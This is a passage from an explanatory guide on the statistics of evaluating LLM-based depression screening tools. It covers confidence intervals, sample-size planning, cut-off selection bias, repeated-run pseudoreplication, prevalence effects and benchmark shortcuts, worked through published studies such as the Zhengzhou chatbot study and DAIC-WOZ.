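Any later change to the model, wording or cut-off creates a new instrument, even if the product keeps its name. If a patient scores 14 in March and 9 in June, and the provider replaced the model in May, nobody can tell from these scores whether she has improved. A clinic can guard against this by storing transcripts, with the patients' consent, and running them through both versions before switching. It should count the decisions that change in each direction, because ten new flags and ten lost ones leave the total the same. If the old version is no longer available, the clinic can compare the new scores with those saved in March, and it needs to set the cut-off again using newly labelled patients.

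## Working out how many cases are needed and reading small studies

Forty local patients are enough to set a rough cut-off, but not to measure how well the tool works. Many published evaluations are not much larger, so readers have to work out how far off their figures could be.

### A chatbot that gives the Beck questionnaire

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, compared a screening chatbot with psychiatrists' diagnoses. The chatbot, a custom version of ChatGPT running GPT-4o, was based on the Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen (BDI-FS), a seven-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 21 with a usual cut-off of 4. It covered the same items in conversation. On self-criticism, for example, it asked whether people blamed themselves for their shortcomings and worried that bad events were their fault. People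 answered in their own words, and the chatbot matched each answer to one of the questionnaire's options and scored it from 0 to 3.

The participants came from a centre at Zhengzhou Normal University in China that offers consultations to students and local residents. The centre's psychiatrists had diagnosed depression in 49 of the 164 eligible adults. The team did not invite 12 people with severe depression, because nobody had established that the chatbot was safe for them. After withdrawals, technical failures and a few exclusions, 115 people remained, 28 with depression and 87 without.

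Participants used the chatbot and filled in a PHQ-9, in varying order, within 48 hours of their consultation. The research assistants did not know the diagnoses, but participants may have known their own, which could have influenced what they told the chatbot.

| | Flagged, of 28 with depression | Flagged, of 87 without | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, cut-off 3 | 25 | 10 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 0.953 |
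| PHQ-9, cut-off 5 | 20 | 12 | 71.4% | 86.2% | 0.859 |

The chatbot did better than the PHQ-9 on every measure, but by less than the paper suggests. The paper reports 88.7% agreement with the diagnosis for the chatbot and 71.4% for the PHQ-9, but 71.4% is the PHQ-9's sensitivity. Based on the counts, the PHQ-9 agreed with the diagnosis for 95 of 115 people, or 82.6%.

The PHQ-9 also did unusually badly in this sample. People with depression had a median score of only 6, and the usual cut-off of 10 would have found at most 7 of the 28. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 13 among people with major depression in the studies it pooled. This sample left out the 12 most unwell patients, which probably explains part of the difference.

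The chatbot found five more people with depression than the PHQ-9 did. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question when they answer the same questions, and two tools that assess the same patients should likewise be compared patient by patient. In the best case for the chatbot, it caught everyone the PHQ-9 caught and five others. If the two tools were equally good, all five disagreements would still favour the same tool 2 × (1/2)^5 ≈ 6% of the time. That is just above the conventional 5% threshold, and any other pattern of disagreement that gives a five-person difference would be weaker evidence.

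### From 25 of 28 to an interval

Another 28 people with depression from the same centre would have given a somewhat different sensitivity. A 95% confidence interval shows how different. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many studies, should capture the true value about 95% of the time. The textbook formula, where p is the observed share and n the number of people, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

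For 25 of 28, this gives 77.8% to 100.7%, but sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the textbook interval can also become less reliable as the sample grows. When the true share is 50%, the interval contains that value 95.3% of the time with 17 people but only 91.9% of the time with 40. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval.

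The Wilson interval contains every true value that would make the observed result unsurprising. If the chatbot's true sensitivity were 72.8%, it would find 20.4 of 28 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.35. The observed 25 is 1.96 standard deviations above that average, so 72.8% is the lowest value that stays in. If the true sensitivity were 96.3%, the average would be 27 with a standard deviation of 1, and 25 would be 1.96 standard deviations below it. The formula finds both limits at once, with z = 1.96:

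(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 25 of 28, the interval is (0.893 + 0.069 ± 0.134) / 1.137, or about 73% to 96%, so the chatbot might miss as few as one in 25 people with depression or more than one in four. The PHQ-9 detected 20 of 28, which gives an interval of 53% to 85%. The interval for the chatbot's specificity is narrower (80% to 94%) because it is based on more people, the 87 without depression.

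The interval accounts only for chance, not for problems such as dropout. Seven of the invited people with depression withdrew or lost their session to a technical fault. If all seven were counted as missed cases, sensitivity would be 25 of 35, or 71%. Jin and colleagues argue that the technical faults probably had nothing to do with depression. Withdrawal rates were similar in the two groups, at 19% of the invited people with depression and 22% of those without, which supports their argument.

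A study with 28 cases is not unusually small for this field. In *Sample size and precision of estimates in studies of depression screening tool*, Nassar, Levis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 106 studies that compared screening tools, mostly questionnaires, with diagnostic interviews. The median study had 37 people with depression. Only 7% of the studies had a confidence interval for sensitivity no wider than 10 percentage points. More than half had an interval at least 21 points wide, and the chatbot's interval is 23 points wide.

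Studies of software that analyses speech or language are also small. The median number of participants was 118 in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review limited to data with clinical diagnoses. Six of the ten studies in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* used the same collections of recorded interviews, which covered 275 people in total, so six favourable results from them are much weaker evidence than six from different groups of patients.

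### Choosing the cut-off on the people it is scored on

A confidence interval also assumes that the researchers fixed the cut-off beforehand. Jin and colleagues chose theirs after seeing the results, picking the one with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

| Chatbot's cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.4% | 73.6% | 0.70 |
| 3 (chosen) | 89.3% | 88.5% | 0.78 |
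| 4 (usual for the BDI-FS) | 78.6% | 97.7% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 64.3% | 100% | 0.64 |

Three people with depression scored exactly 3. If one of them had scored 2 instead, the usual cut-off of 4 would have had the highest index and the reported sensitivity would have been 78.6%. Ordinary run-to-run variance could easily cause a one-point change like that.

Levis and colleagues measured how much this way of choosing a cut-off overstates a tool's accuracy. They treated the pooled PHQ-9 data of Negeri and colleagues as a complete population in which the best cut-off was 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and picked the best cut-off in each sample, as researchers would in a small study.

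| People per sample | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

In samples of 100, the cut-off that looked best ranged from 2 to 21, and it was 8 in only 17% of samples. When a cut-off of 8 was fixed in advance for every sample, the average sensitivity was within one percentage point of the true value at every sample size.

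About 10% of people in the pooled data had depression, so 28 cases correspond to a sample of about 280 people. On that basis, the chatbot's 89.3% is probably a few points too high, although the BDI-FS is a different scale. The PHQ-9's cut-off of 5 came from the same procedure, so the method did not obviously favour the chatbot.

Levis and colleagues recommend publishing results for every possible cut-off. Jin and colleagues reported results only for cut-offs of 1 to 5 on the chatbot's scale of 0 to 21, but these include the standard cut-off of 4. Readers can therefore look up the sensitivity at that cut-off (22 of 28 cases) and calculate its confidence interval (60% to 90%).

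Choosing a prompt by its results on the test data causes the same problem. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 28 people with depression, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 85%. If the prompts made independent mistakes, the chance that at least one found 27 or all 28 people would be 73%. The team would then report a sensitivity of 96% or more for a prompt no better than the others. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

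### Keeping test cases apart

The solution is to develop the tool on one set of cases and test it on another. Li, Zirikly and colleagues did this in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, using psychiatrists' notes from two Johns Hopkins hospitals. GPT-4o read each note and rated the severity of the patient's illness from 1 (not at all ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). The study did not test screening, because all the patients already had a diagnosis of major depression.

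The team randomly drew 70 notes for development and another 77 for testing from a pool of 499. Three psychiatrists independently rated the 70 development notes, then discussed the ten on which any two of them differed by at least two points. On the development notes, the prompt did not properly handle patients who had been depressed for weeks but were now improving. Before testing the model on the 77 new notes, the team told it to give priority to the patient's current state.

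Li and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement between pairs of psychiatrists was 0.77 to 0.78. GPT-4o's agreement with the psychiatrists' average was 0.85, with a confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.90. This comparison favors the model, because an average of three ratings is steadier than any one of them. GPT-4o matched the average exactly on 46 of the 77 notes and was off by two points or more on only one.

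The team had calculated beforehand that 77 notes would be enough to estimate a kappa of 0.8 to within about 0.1, and the estimate was that precise. So 77 cases can be enough to measure overall agreement on a scale, but they would be too few to measure sensitivity in a waiting room, where perhaps eight of 77 people would have depression.

The development and test sets may not have been fully separate, because the pool could include two notes from the same hospital stay and one could have ended up in each set. Splitting by patient avoids this. The three psychiatrists were also study authors and rated only the written notes, so their agreement with GPT-4o doesn't show that either would match a psychiatrist who had met the patient.

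### How many patients a study needs

To plan a study, researchers choose the sensitivity they expect, p, and the margin of error they can accept, d. The number of people with the condition they need is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an expected sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, requires 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or 196 people with depression. If the study enrols patients as they arrive and 10% of them have depression, it needs 196 / 0.10 = 1,960 patients. Dividing by prevalence is part of a method that *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* attributes to Buderer. For specificity, researchers divide by the share of patients without depression. With the same margin, an expected specificity of 85% needs 196 / 0.90, or 218 patients.

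| Margin around 85% | People with depression | Patients at 5% prevalence | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 49 | 980 | 490 | 196 |
| ±7 points | 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| ±5 points | 196 | 3,920 | 1,960 | 784 |
| ±3 points | 545 | 10,900 | 5,450 | 2,180 |

The acceptable margin of error depends on the decision. If a clinic would reject any tool with a sensitivity below 80%, a result of 85% is convincing only with a margin of 5 points or less. If the clinic would accept anything above 70%, 49 people with depression might be enough.

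These numbers are minimums. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) used a stricter method for calculating intervals, which requires 395 patients for an expected sensitivity of 90%, a margin of 5 points and a prevalence of 40%. The simple formula gives 348. Clinics also need to invite extra patients because not everyone who is invited will complete the study. Jin and colleagues invited 152 people, and 115 completed the study. At that rate, a clinic would have to invite about 2,600 patients to end up with 1,960.

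Jin and colleagues based their sample size on agreement, calculating that 85 participants would be enough to distinguish a kappa of 0.8 from one of 0.39. They exceeded that number, but this did not guarantee a precise estimate of sensitivity. Only 12 of the 106 studies in the review by Nassar and colleagues described a sound sample size calculation for sensitivity and specificity.

Screening is meant to find people whose depression nobody has recognised, so recruiting 196 people from a depression clinic is a poor substitute for interviewing 1,960 patients, though it would be quicker. Nassar and colleagues left out studies made up entirely of people in, or seeking, mental health care for the same reason.

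### No missed crises in 30 cases

Some failures are so serious that developers hope to see none at all. Suppose a tool should alert a clinician whenever a patient describes a suicide plan, and it does so in all 30 test transcripts that contain one (an invented example). Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the tool missed a share m of such cases, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be (1 − m)^30. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for m, which gives the upper limit

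m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool catches all 30 crises in a study, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 9.5%, so it might still miss almost one crisis in ten. A tool that misses one in 20 would catch all 30 in 21% of such studies. The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n, where n is the number of crises, which gives 10% for 30. The tool would need to catch about 300 crises without missing one to lower the limit to 1%. A two-sided 95% interval such as Wilson's gives a slightly higher limit for 30 crises, about 11%.

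Here n is the number of crises, not patients. If 2% of a clinic's patients describe a crisis to the tool, observing 30 crises would require about 1,500 patients. The Zhengzhou study can't supply this evidence, even if all 115 conversations went smoothly, because the researchers did not invite anyone with an acute suicide risk.

Someone also has to look for missed cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched for them. If nobody reads the conversations the tool did not flag, the number of known misses will be zero, however many cases the tool missed.

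### Ten runs are not ten patients

Running a tool repeatedly on the same few cases adds results without adding patients. Suppose a team writes ten vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients, and runs the tool ten times on each. The tool gives the right answer in 90 of the 100 runs. If these were 100 different people, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would be 83% to 94%. But the tool may have been right every time on nine vignettes and wrong every time on the tenth. With ten other vignettes, it might have failed on three, or none.

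The design effect corrects for this. It shows how much larger the variance of an average is when the results come in groups, where m is the number of runs per case:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here the ICC applies to right and wrong answers instead of scores. With an ICC of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, so 100 runs carry about as much information as 100 / 9.1 = 11 independent cases. The confidence interval for 90% correct is then 61% to 98%. More runs of the same ten vignettes would hardly help, because each vignette can never provide more information than 1/ICC = 1.1 independent cases, or about 11 for all ten.

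*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, describes treating repeated measurements as independent cases as "sacrificial pseudoreplication", a term from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. An ICC of 0.9 is realistic for LLMs. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the correct one. On the more balanced of their two sets of questions, the ICC was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten runs gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.59 to 0.95 on programming tasks. Neither study involved patients, but a screening tool that passes its repeat test will probably also have a high ICC.

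Miller recommends averaging all the runs of each case first and calculating the margin of error from those averages, so that ten vignettes count as ten cases however many times each is run. Repeated runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from run-to-run variance. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 100% from question to question. Two runs per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For a tool with an ICC of 0.9, repetition can remove at most a tenth of the variance. Once a repeat test has measured run-to-run variance, a team limited to 100 runs learns more about accuracy by running 100 vignettes once each than by running ten vignettes ten times each.

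### What a handful of cases can do

Small sets of cases are still useful in development, because a single case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Developers should pick difficult cases on purpose, because random cases are a slow way to find failures. A failure that affects 5% of patients has only a 40% chance of appearing in ten random cases. Li and colleagues read the 31 notes on which GPT-4o's rating differed from the psychiatrists' average. They found that the model tended to rate patients as too well if the note described an unremarkable examination and mentioned symptoms only briefly, and as too ill if the note mentioned anxiety or the patient was in hospital. A developer can write new test cases for each of these patterns.

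A few cases can also help a team revise a prompt, as the 70 development notes did, and plan a larger study by showing how many people agree to take part and how many sessions fail. They can also rule out a very bad tool. In Carter and Woolson's example, the cancer drug cisplatin causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the true rate with the treatment is below 31% with 90% confidence. Similarly, a tool that misses half of all crises would have only a 3% chance of catching five in a row.

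A handful of cases cannot establish how often a tool is right. If a tool gets nine out of ten cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 60% to 98%, so it could be excellent or poor.

A small study also cannot show that a tool is safe for a particular group. Only seven of the 28 people with depression in the Zhengzhou study were men, and only five lived in rural areas. Even if the chatbot had detected depression in all seven men, its true miss rate for men could be as high as 35%. In the study of clinical notes, agreement did not differ significantly by age, sex or race, but only 27 of the 77 notes concerned patients who were not white, so the statistical test could have missed a moderate difference. The study did detect a large difference by note length, with agreement of 0.72 for notes below the median length and 0.92 for the others. Li and colleagues therefore suggest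 that a person may need to review short notes.

Small samples also can't reliably rank models unless one is far better than another. On the 77 notes, GPT-4o's agreement with the psychiatrists' average was 0.85 without worked examples in its prompt and 0.84 with them, which is no real difference. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.70, was clearly behind. With ten cases, even a gap that looks large means little. If one model gets nine right and another gets seven, they may disagree on only two cases, and both disagreements would favour the same model half the time even if the models were equally good.

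## Why a good score on existing data does not predict results in a clinic

Even a benchmark of 10,000 interviews can mislead a clinic if its people, labels or conversations differ from the clinic's own. Adding more cases would narrow the confidence intervals around a tool's sensitivity and specificity, but it wouldn't remove these differences. Most of the differences found in studies of LLM screening make a tool look better than it will be in use, and researchers can check for most of them before any patient uses the tool.

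### From 200 interviews to 1,000 patients

In the invented benchmark of 200 interviews, half the people had depression, and the tool's sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value were all 85%. Suppose a practice uses the tool on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have depression, and that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Invented example | Depression | No depression | Total |
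|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is now 85/220, or 39%. The tool still wrongly flags 15% of people without depression, but there are now nine such people for every person with it. In general:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

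| Share of patients with depression | Flagged per 1,000 | Flagged people who have depression | Cleared people who have depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 85% | 15% |
| 25% | 325 | 65% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 220 | 39% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 185 | 23% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 164 | 10% | 0.4% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before screening, the odds that a patient in the practice has depression are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies these odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. The odds become 5.7 to 9, which is again a probability of 39%.

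Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most patients don't have depression. Perfect sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value to only 43%, but a specificity of 95% would raise it to 65%.

A positive predictive value of 39% is no reason to reject the tool. The PHQ-9 had the same sensitivity and specificity in the pooled data of Negeri and colleagues, so it would also produce 135 false alarms per 1,000 patients. But a practice that promises every flagged patient a diagnostic interview within two weeks has to plan for 220 interviews per 1,000 patients screened. The benchmark's 85% would have led it to expect about 100.

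To repeat this calculation, a clinic needs to estimate what share of its own patients have depression, preferably from diagnostic interviews. The share who score 10 or more on a questionnaire is a poor substitute because many patients who score that high don't have major depression. Study samples are an even worse guide. In Jin and colleagues' study, 24% of participants had depression, and 30% of the 189 people in Lin's first set of interviews scored above the PHQ-8 cut-off.

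The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over from the benchmark to the clinic, and often they don't.

### What an accuracy of 86% can hide

In the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, a program that labels everyone as not depressed is almost as accurate as the best model. The 555 participants described the previous day, a very positive event, a very negative one, a time when they felt supported and a time when they felt rejected. Nobody asked them about symptoms in that conversation. Five models, including GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek, judged the transcripts, while the SCID diagnoses came from a separate interview.

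| Condition | People with it | Accuracy of giving everyone the same answer | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 81 (14.6%) | 85.4% | 86% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 125 (22.5%) | 77.5% | 81% |
| Anxiety disorder | 150 (27.0%) | 73.0% | 72% |
| Any current disorder | 286 (51.7%) | 51.7% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 Mini was the only one of the five models that did better than the fixed answer on depression, and none did on anxiety.

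Zhu and colleagues' discussion concentrates on accuracy, but their other figures imply that GPT-4.1 Mini's sensitivity for depression was 28%. They counted certain words in the model's written reasons and published the average counts for the people with depression it had found and those it had missed. Each count is a whole number, so a group of a given size can produce only certain averages. The only split of the 81 people with depression that fits both averages and the reported accuracy is 23 found and 58 missed.

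The model also wrongly flagged about 20 of the 474 people without depression, a specificity of about 96%. These errors nearly cancel out the 23 people with depression it correctly flagged, so its accuracy is almost the same as that of flagging no one.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is harder to inflate in this way. It is 1 if the tool's decisions match the diagnoses perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to them:

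MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

When screening for depression, GPT-4.1 Mini correctly flagged 23 people and correctly cleared 454, but wrongly flagged 20 and wrongly cleared 58. Its Matthews correlation coefficient is therefore (23 × 454 − 20 × 58) / √(43 × 81 × 474 × 512), or about 0.32. The highest coefficient that Zhu and colleagues report for any model and condition is 0.38.

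To look for a pattern in the missed cases, they used software to search GPT-4.1 Mini's reasons for words about symptoms, impairment (such as being unable to work) and "protective" circumstances (such as coping well, functioning normally or having a supportive family). When the model missed someone with an anxiety disorder, its reasons contained more symptom words on average than when it identified the disorder (4.2 against 3.5), and more protective words (1.3 against 0.7). The gap in symptom words was wider for post-traumatic stress disorder (6.3 against 4.7). For depression, the clearest difference was that the model rarely mentioned impairment for the people it missed (0.16 against 0.57).

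Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often noticed symptoms but discounted them if the person seemed to be functioning well. That would be a serious fault in a screening tool, since many people with anxiety or depression go to work and have supportive families. The evidence is suggestive at best. Zhu and colleagues stress that the reasons a model writes need not be what produced its answer. A count of symptom words may also include symptoms that the model said were absent. Their sample answer, for example, mentions low mood and hopelessness only to say that the participant reported neither.

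Readers can compare a tool's accuracy with that of a program that gives everyone the same answer, then ask for sensitivity and specificity separately. Accuracy can also mislead in comparisons between groups. GPT-4.1 Mini was right about depression for 91% of men and 82% of women, but a tool that works equally well for both could still be right more often for men if fewer of them had depression.

### Asking the questions that define the answer

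GPT-4.1 Mini may have missed so many people partly because nobody had asked them about symptoms. Many studies give the model an easier task. In what Li, Hussain and colleagues call a "mirror" test, the model predicts a person's depression score from the same interview answers that determined the score. Psychologists call this overlap criterion contamination.

*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this inflates results. The study recruited 110 people at a university, and each had two interviews in one session. The first covered life history, with broad questions about education, work, relationships, sleep, eating, health and coping. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of major depression over the past two weeks, and the number of symptoms present gave a score from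 0 to 10. Three models then predicted the score, once from each transcript.

| GPT-4 Turbo | From the symptom interview | From the life history |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the interview score | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Share of the variation in that score explained (R²) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with the person's PHQ-9 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The people, the model and the score were the same in both columns, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.57 comes from the change of conversation. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B showed a similar gap. Li, Hussain and colleagues argue that a mirror test measures reliability, meaning how well a second rater agrees with the first, and that only the life-history result tests whether a model can recognise depression. They consider 0.57 strong, because different methods of measuring the same trait often correlate at only about 0.30.

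The advantage of the symptom interview vanished when the predictions were compared with the PHQ-9, which participants had filled in separately, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The interview score itself correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, so even a model that reproduced that score perfectly could not have done much better than 0.53. With 110 people, the interval around 0.55 also runs from about 0.40 to 0.67, so a moderate difference is still possible.

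A tool that will ask patients about symptoms should be tested on conversations about symptoms, but the diagnoses used to score it must come from a source other than those conversations. Jin and colleagues' study met this condition because psychiatrists diagnosed the participants in separate consultations.

Even psychiatrists' ratings are not independent of a model's if both are based on the same conversation. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 adults receiving cancer care at three South Korean hospitals. Psychiatrists interviewed them and rated 39 items, mostly symptoms, during the interviews. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash later rated the transcripts and agreed well with the psychiatrists (ICC 0.82 to 0.87). But a psychiatrist had asked the questions, and the models also received the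 passage the psychiatrist had marked for each item. A tool that interviews patients by itself would have neither advantage.

Labels from questionnaires add a further layer of error. Suppose that the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% against a clinician's diagnosis, and that an LLM tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% against the PHQ-9 (the second figure is invented). If the two make their mistakes independently, the tool flags a person with depression in two ways: the questionnaire is right and the tool agrees with it, or the questionnaire is wrong and the tool disagrees. The tool's sensitivity against the diagnosis is therefore

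0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

By the same reasoning, its specificity is also 74.5%. If 10% of patients have depression, the positive predictive value would fall from 39% to 25%. In reality the tool and the questionnaire would share some mistakes, for instance about people who play down their symptoms in any setting, so the drop may be smaller. Finding out requires clinicians to interview some of the people without seeing the tool's result or the questionnaire.

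*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found only 17 in which researchers reported that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. In 137, researchers used their own methods, such as searching for keywords, or did not explain how they had labelled people.

### What Ellie's questions give away

Much of this research uses one collection, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), which contains the 189 interviews with Ellie, the animated interviewer, that Lin first analysed. The University of Southern California recorded them as part of an effort to build a computer agent that interviews people and detects signs of mental illness, according to the collection's documentation, *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*. "Wizard of Oz" means that a person in another room controlled Ellie, choosing from 191 prepared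 prompts. These included questions about sleep or daily life and responses such as "uh huh" or "that's great". The participants were US veterans and members of the public.

The standard split has 107 interviews for training a model, 35 for development (choosing among versions of it) and 47 for a final test. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of language model on the training interviews, with one version of each reading only the participant's words and another reading only Ellie's.

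The versions that read only Ellie's words did at least as well. With the better kind of model, macro-F1 on the 35 development interviews was 0.88 from Ellie's words and 0.85 from the participants'. That is a difference of about one person, so it doesn't show that Ellie's words are more informative. But a model that never reads a patient's answers should not be able to detect depression.

Ellie's operator reacted to what people said. If a participant answered yes to "have you been diagnosed with depression", Ellie might go on to ask how long ago that was, whether the participant still went to therapy and why they had stopped. The model learned to detect these follow-up questions, most of which came after the midpoint. The other kind of model scored 0.84 on the second half of Ellie's words, the same as on the whole interview, but only 0.60 on the first half.

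Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the experiment on the extended set, in which software controls Ellie, and on ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 people without it. The ANDROIDS interviewers were told to say as little as possible, yet one model reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 from their words alone, compared with 0.79 from the participants' words.

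On the 47 held-out test interviews from DAIC-WOZ, the model that had done well with Ellie's words fell from 0.88 to 0.62, and its counterpart that read participants' words fell from 0.85 to 0.59. The other model did clearly better with participants' words than with Ellie's (0.68 against 0.53), so the shortcut doesn't always work on new interviews. The size of the drop is as important as the shortcut, because scores fell even though the test interviews came from the same laboratory as the others. Watawana and colleagues had picked the versions that scored highest on the development interviews, and those high scores were partly luck.

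Many published results have these weaknesses. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, examined 66 papers that estimated depression scores from DAIC-WOZ:

| Practice | Papers (of 66) |
|---|---|
| Ran the experiment only once | 54 |
| Included the interviewer's words | 28, with 17 more unclear |
| Reported results on a held-out test set | 20 |
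| Had the same person in the training and evaluation data | 6, with 16 more unclear |

The last problem arises when researchers cut interviews into short clips and then divide the clips at random between training and test data. A model can recognise a voice or a life story from training and repeat that person's score. Danylenko and Unold trained their own model on the recordings, keeping each person in only one part of the data and leaving out the interviewer's words. It was off by about 5 points on the 24-point PHQ-8 and did worse than giving everyone the average score.

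An LLM that only receives a prompt hasn't learned Ellie's habits from labelled interviews, so it is less exposed to this shortcut than the models in these experiments. It can still infer a lot from a question like "do you still go to therapy now", and adding Ellie's words changed some decisions in Lin's study. The simplest check is to give the tool only the interviewer's words. If it can still tell the groups apart, those words reveal the label.

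Deleting all of Ellie's lines would leave a related problem. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues reproduce, the participant reports being diagnosed with depression at about age ten. A tool that flags this person has picked up a diagnosis that was already known. The invented practice excludes patients with a diagnosed disorder, so sensitivity on DAIC-WOZ would be more relevant to it if researchers calculated it without participants who mention a diagnosis or treatment.

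DAIC-WOZ's faults are well known among people who use it. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026), for example, leaves out ten sessions with problems such as missing questions, long interruptions or a label that contradicts the score. It also describes DAIC-WOZ as a controlled benchmark, not as evidence that a tool is ready for patients.

### Cases the model has met, and cases that are too clear

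An LLM's training data may also include the data used to test it. LLMs are trained on large amounts of public text, and parts of popular benchmarks appear in that text. By 2024 the DAIC-WOZ collection had more than 1,000 citations, and some papers that use it print interview passages beside the participant's label. Reddit posts, which supplied data for 72 of the 201 studies in Bleuze's review, are also public. A model trained on a person's posts, or on a paper discussing them, may give the right answer because of that earlier exposure, which won't help with a new patient.

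Outsiders usually can't find out what a model was trained on, so the best protection is to test it on data that can't have been in its training data. Kim and colleagues did not publish their recordings, transcripts or ratings, or put them in any public repository, before or during the tests, and they sent the models only de-identified transcripts. Interviews recorded after a model's training ended would also work. If a tool does much better on an old public collection than on new private interviews of the same kind, memorization is one likely explanation.

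Benchmarks also tend to contain clear cases. In eRisk, a series of shared research tasks, organisers collected posts from 892 Reddit users for the early detection of depression. They counted 137 users as depressed because they had unambiguously stated a diagnosis. Bleuze explains that "I was diagnosed with depression" qualified, but "I think I have depression" did not. Yet screening is meant to find people who suspect that they are depressed but have never seen a doctor.

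Suppose a tool detects 95% of people whose depression is obvious from what they say and 60% of those whose depression is less obvious. Its sensitivity is 95% on a benchmark with only obvious cases. In a clinic where 60 of every 100 patients with depression are less obvious cases, it detects 38 of the 40 obvious cases and 36 of the other 60. Its sensitivity there is 74%, even if the share of people with depression is the same as in the benchmark.

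Many patients in real interviews describe their symptoms ambiguously. Kim and colleagues had clinicians review each item on which a model and the psychiatrist disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant. For GPT-4o, they traced 97 of 248 disagreements (39%) to ambiguity in what the patient had said. Vignettes that researchers write to illustrate a disorder rarely have this problem, because the writer decides what the patient reveals.

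Researchers can test for this by reporting sensitivity separately for mild, moderate and severe cases, and by checking the tool's results for people just above and just below the reference cut-off. If a benchmark includes no one near the cut-off, the sensitivity measured on it applies only to clear cases.

### What people do with a capable model

In the tests described so far, the model received a complete transcript and returned an answer. In use, people decide what to tell it and what to do with its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much these decisions reduce performance. Their study covered general medicine, not depression screening, but it is one of the few large experiments to compare models working alone with people using them.

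Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a young man gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

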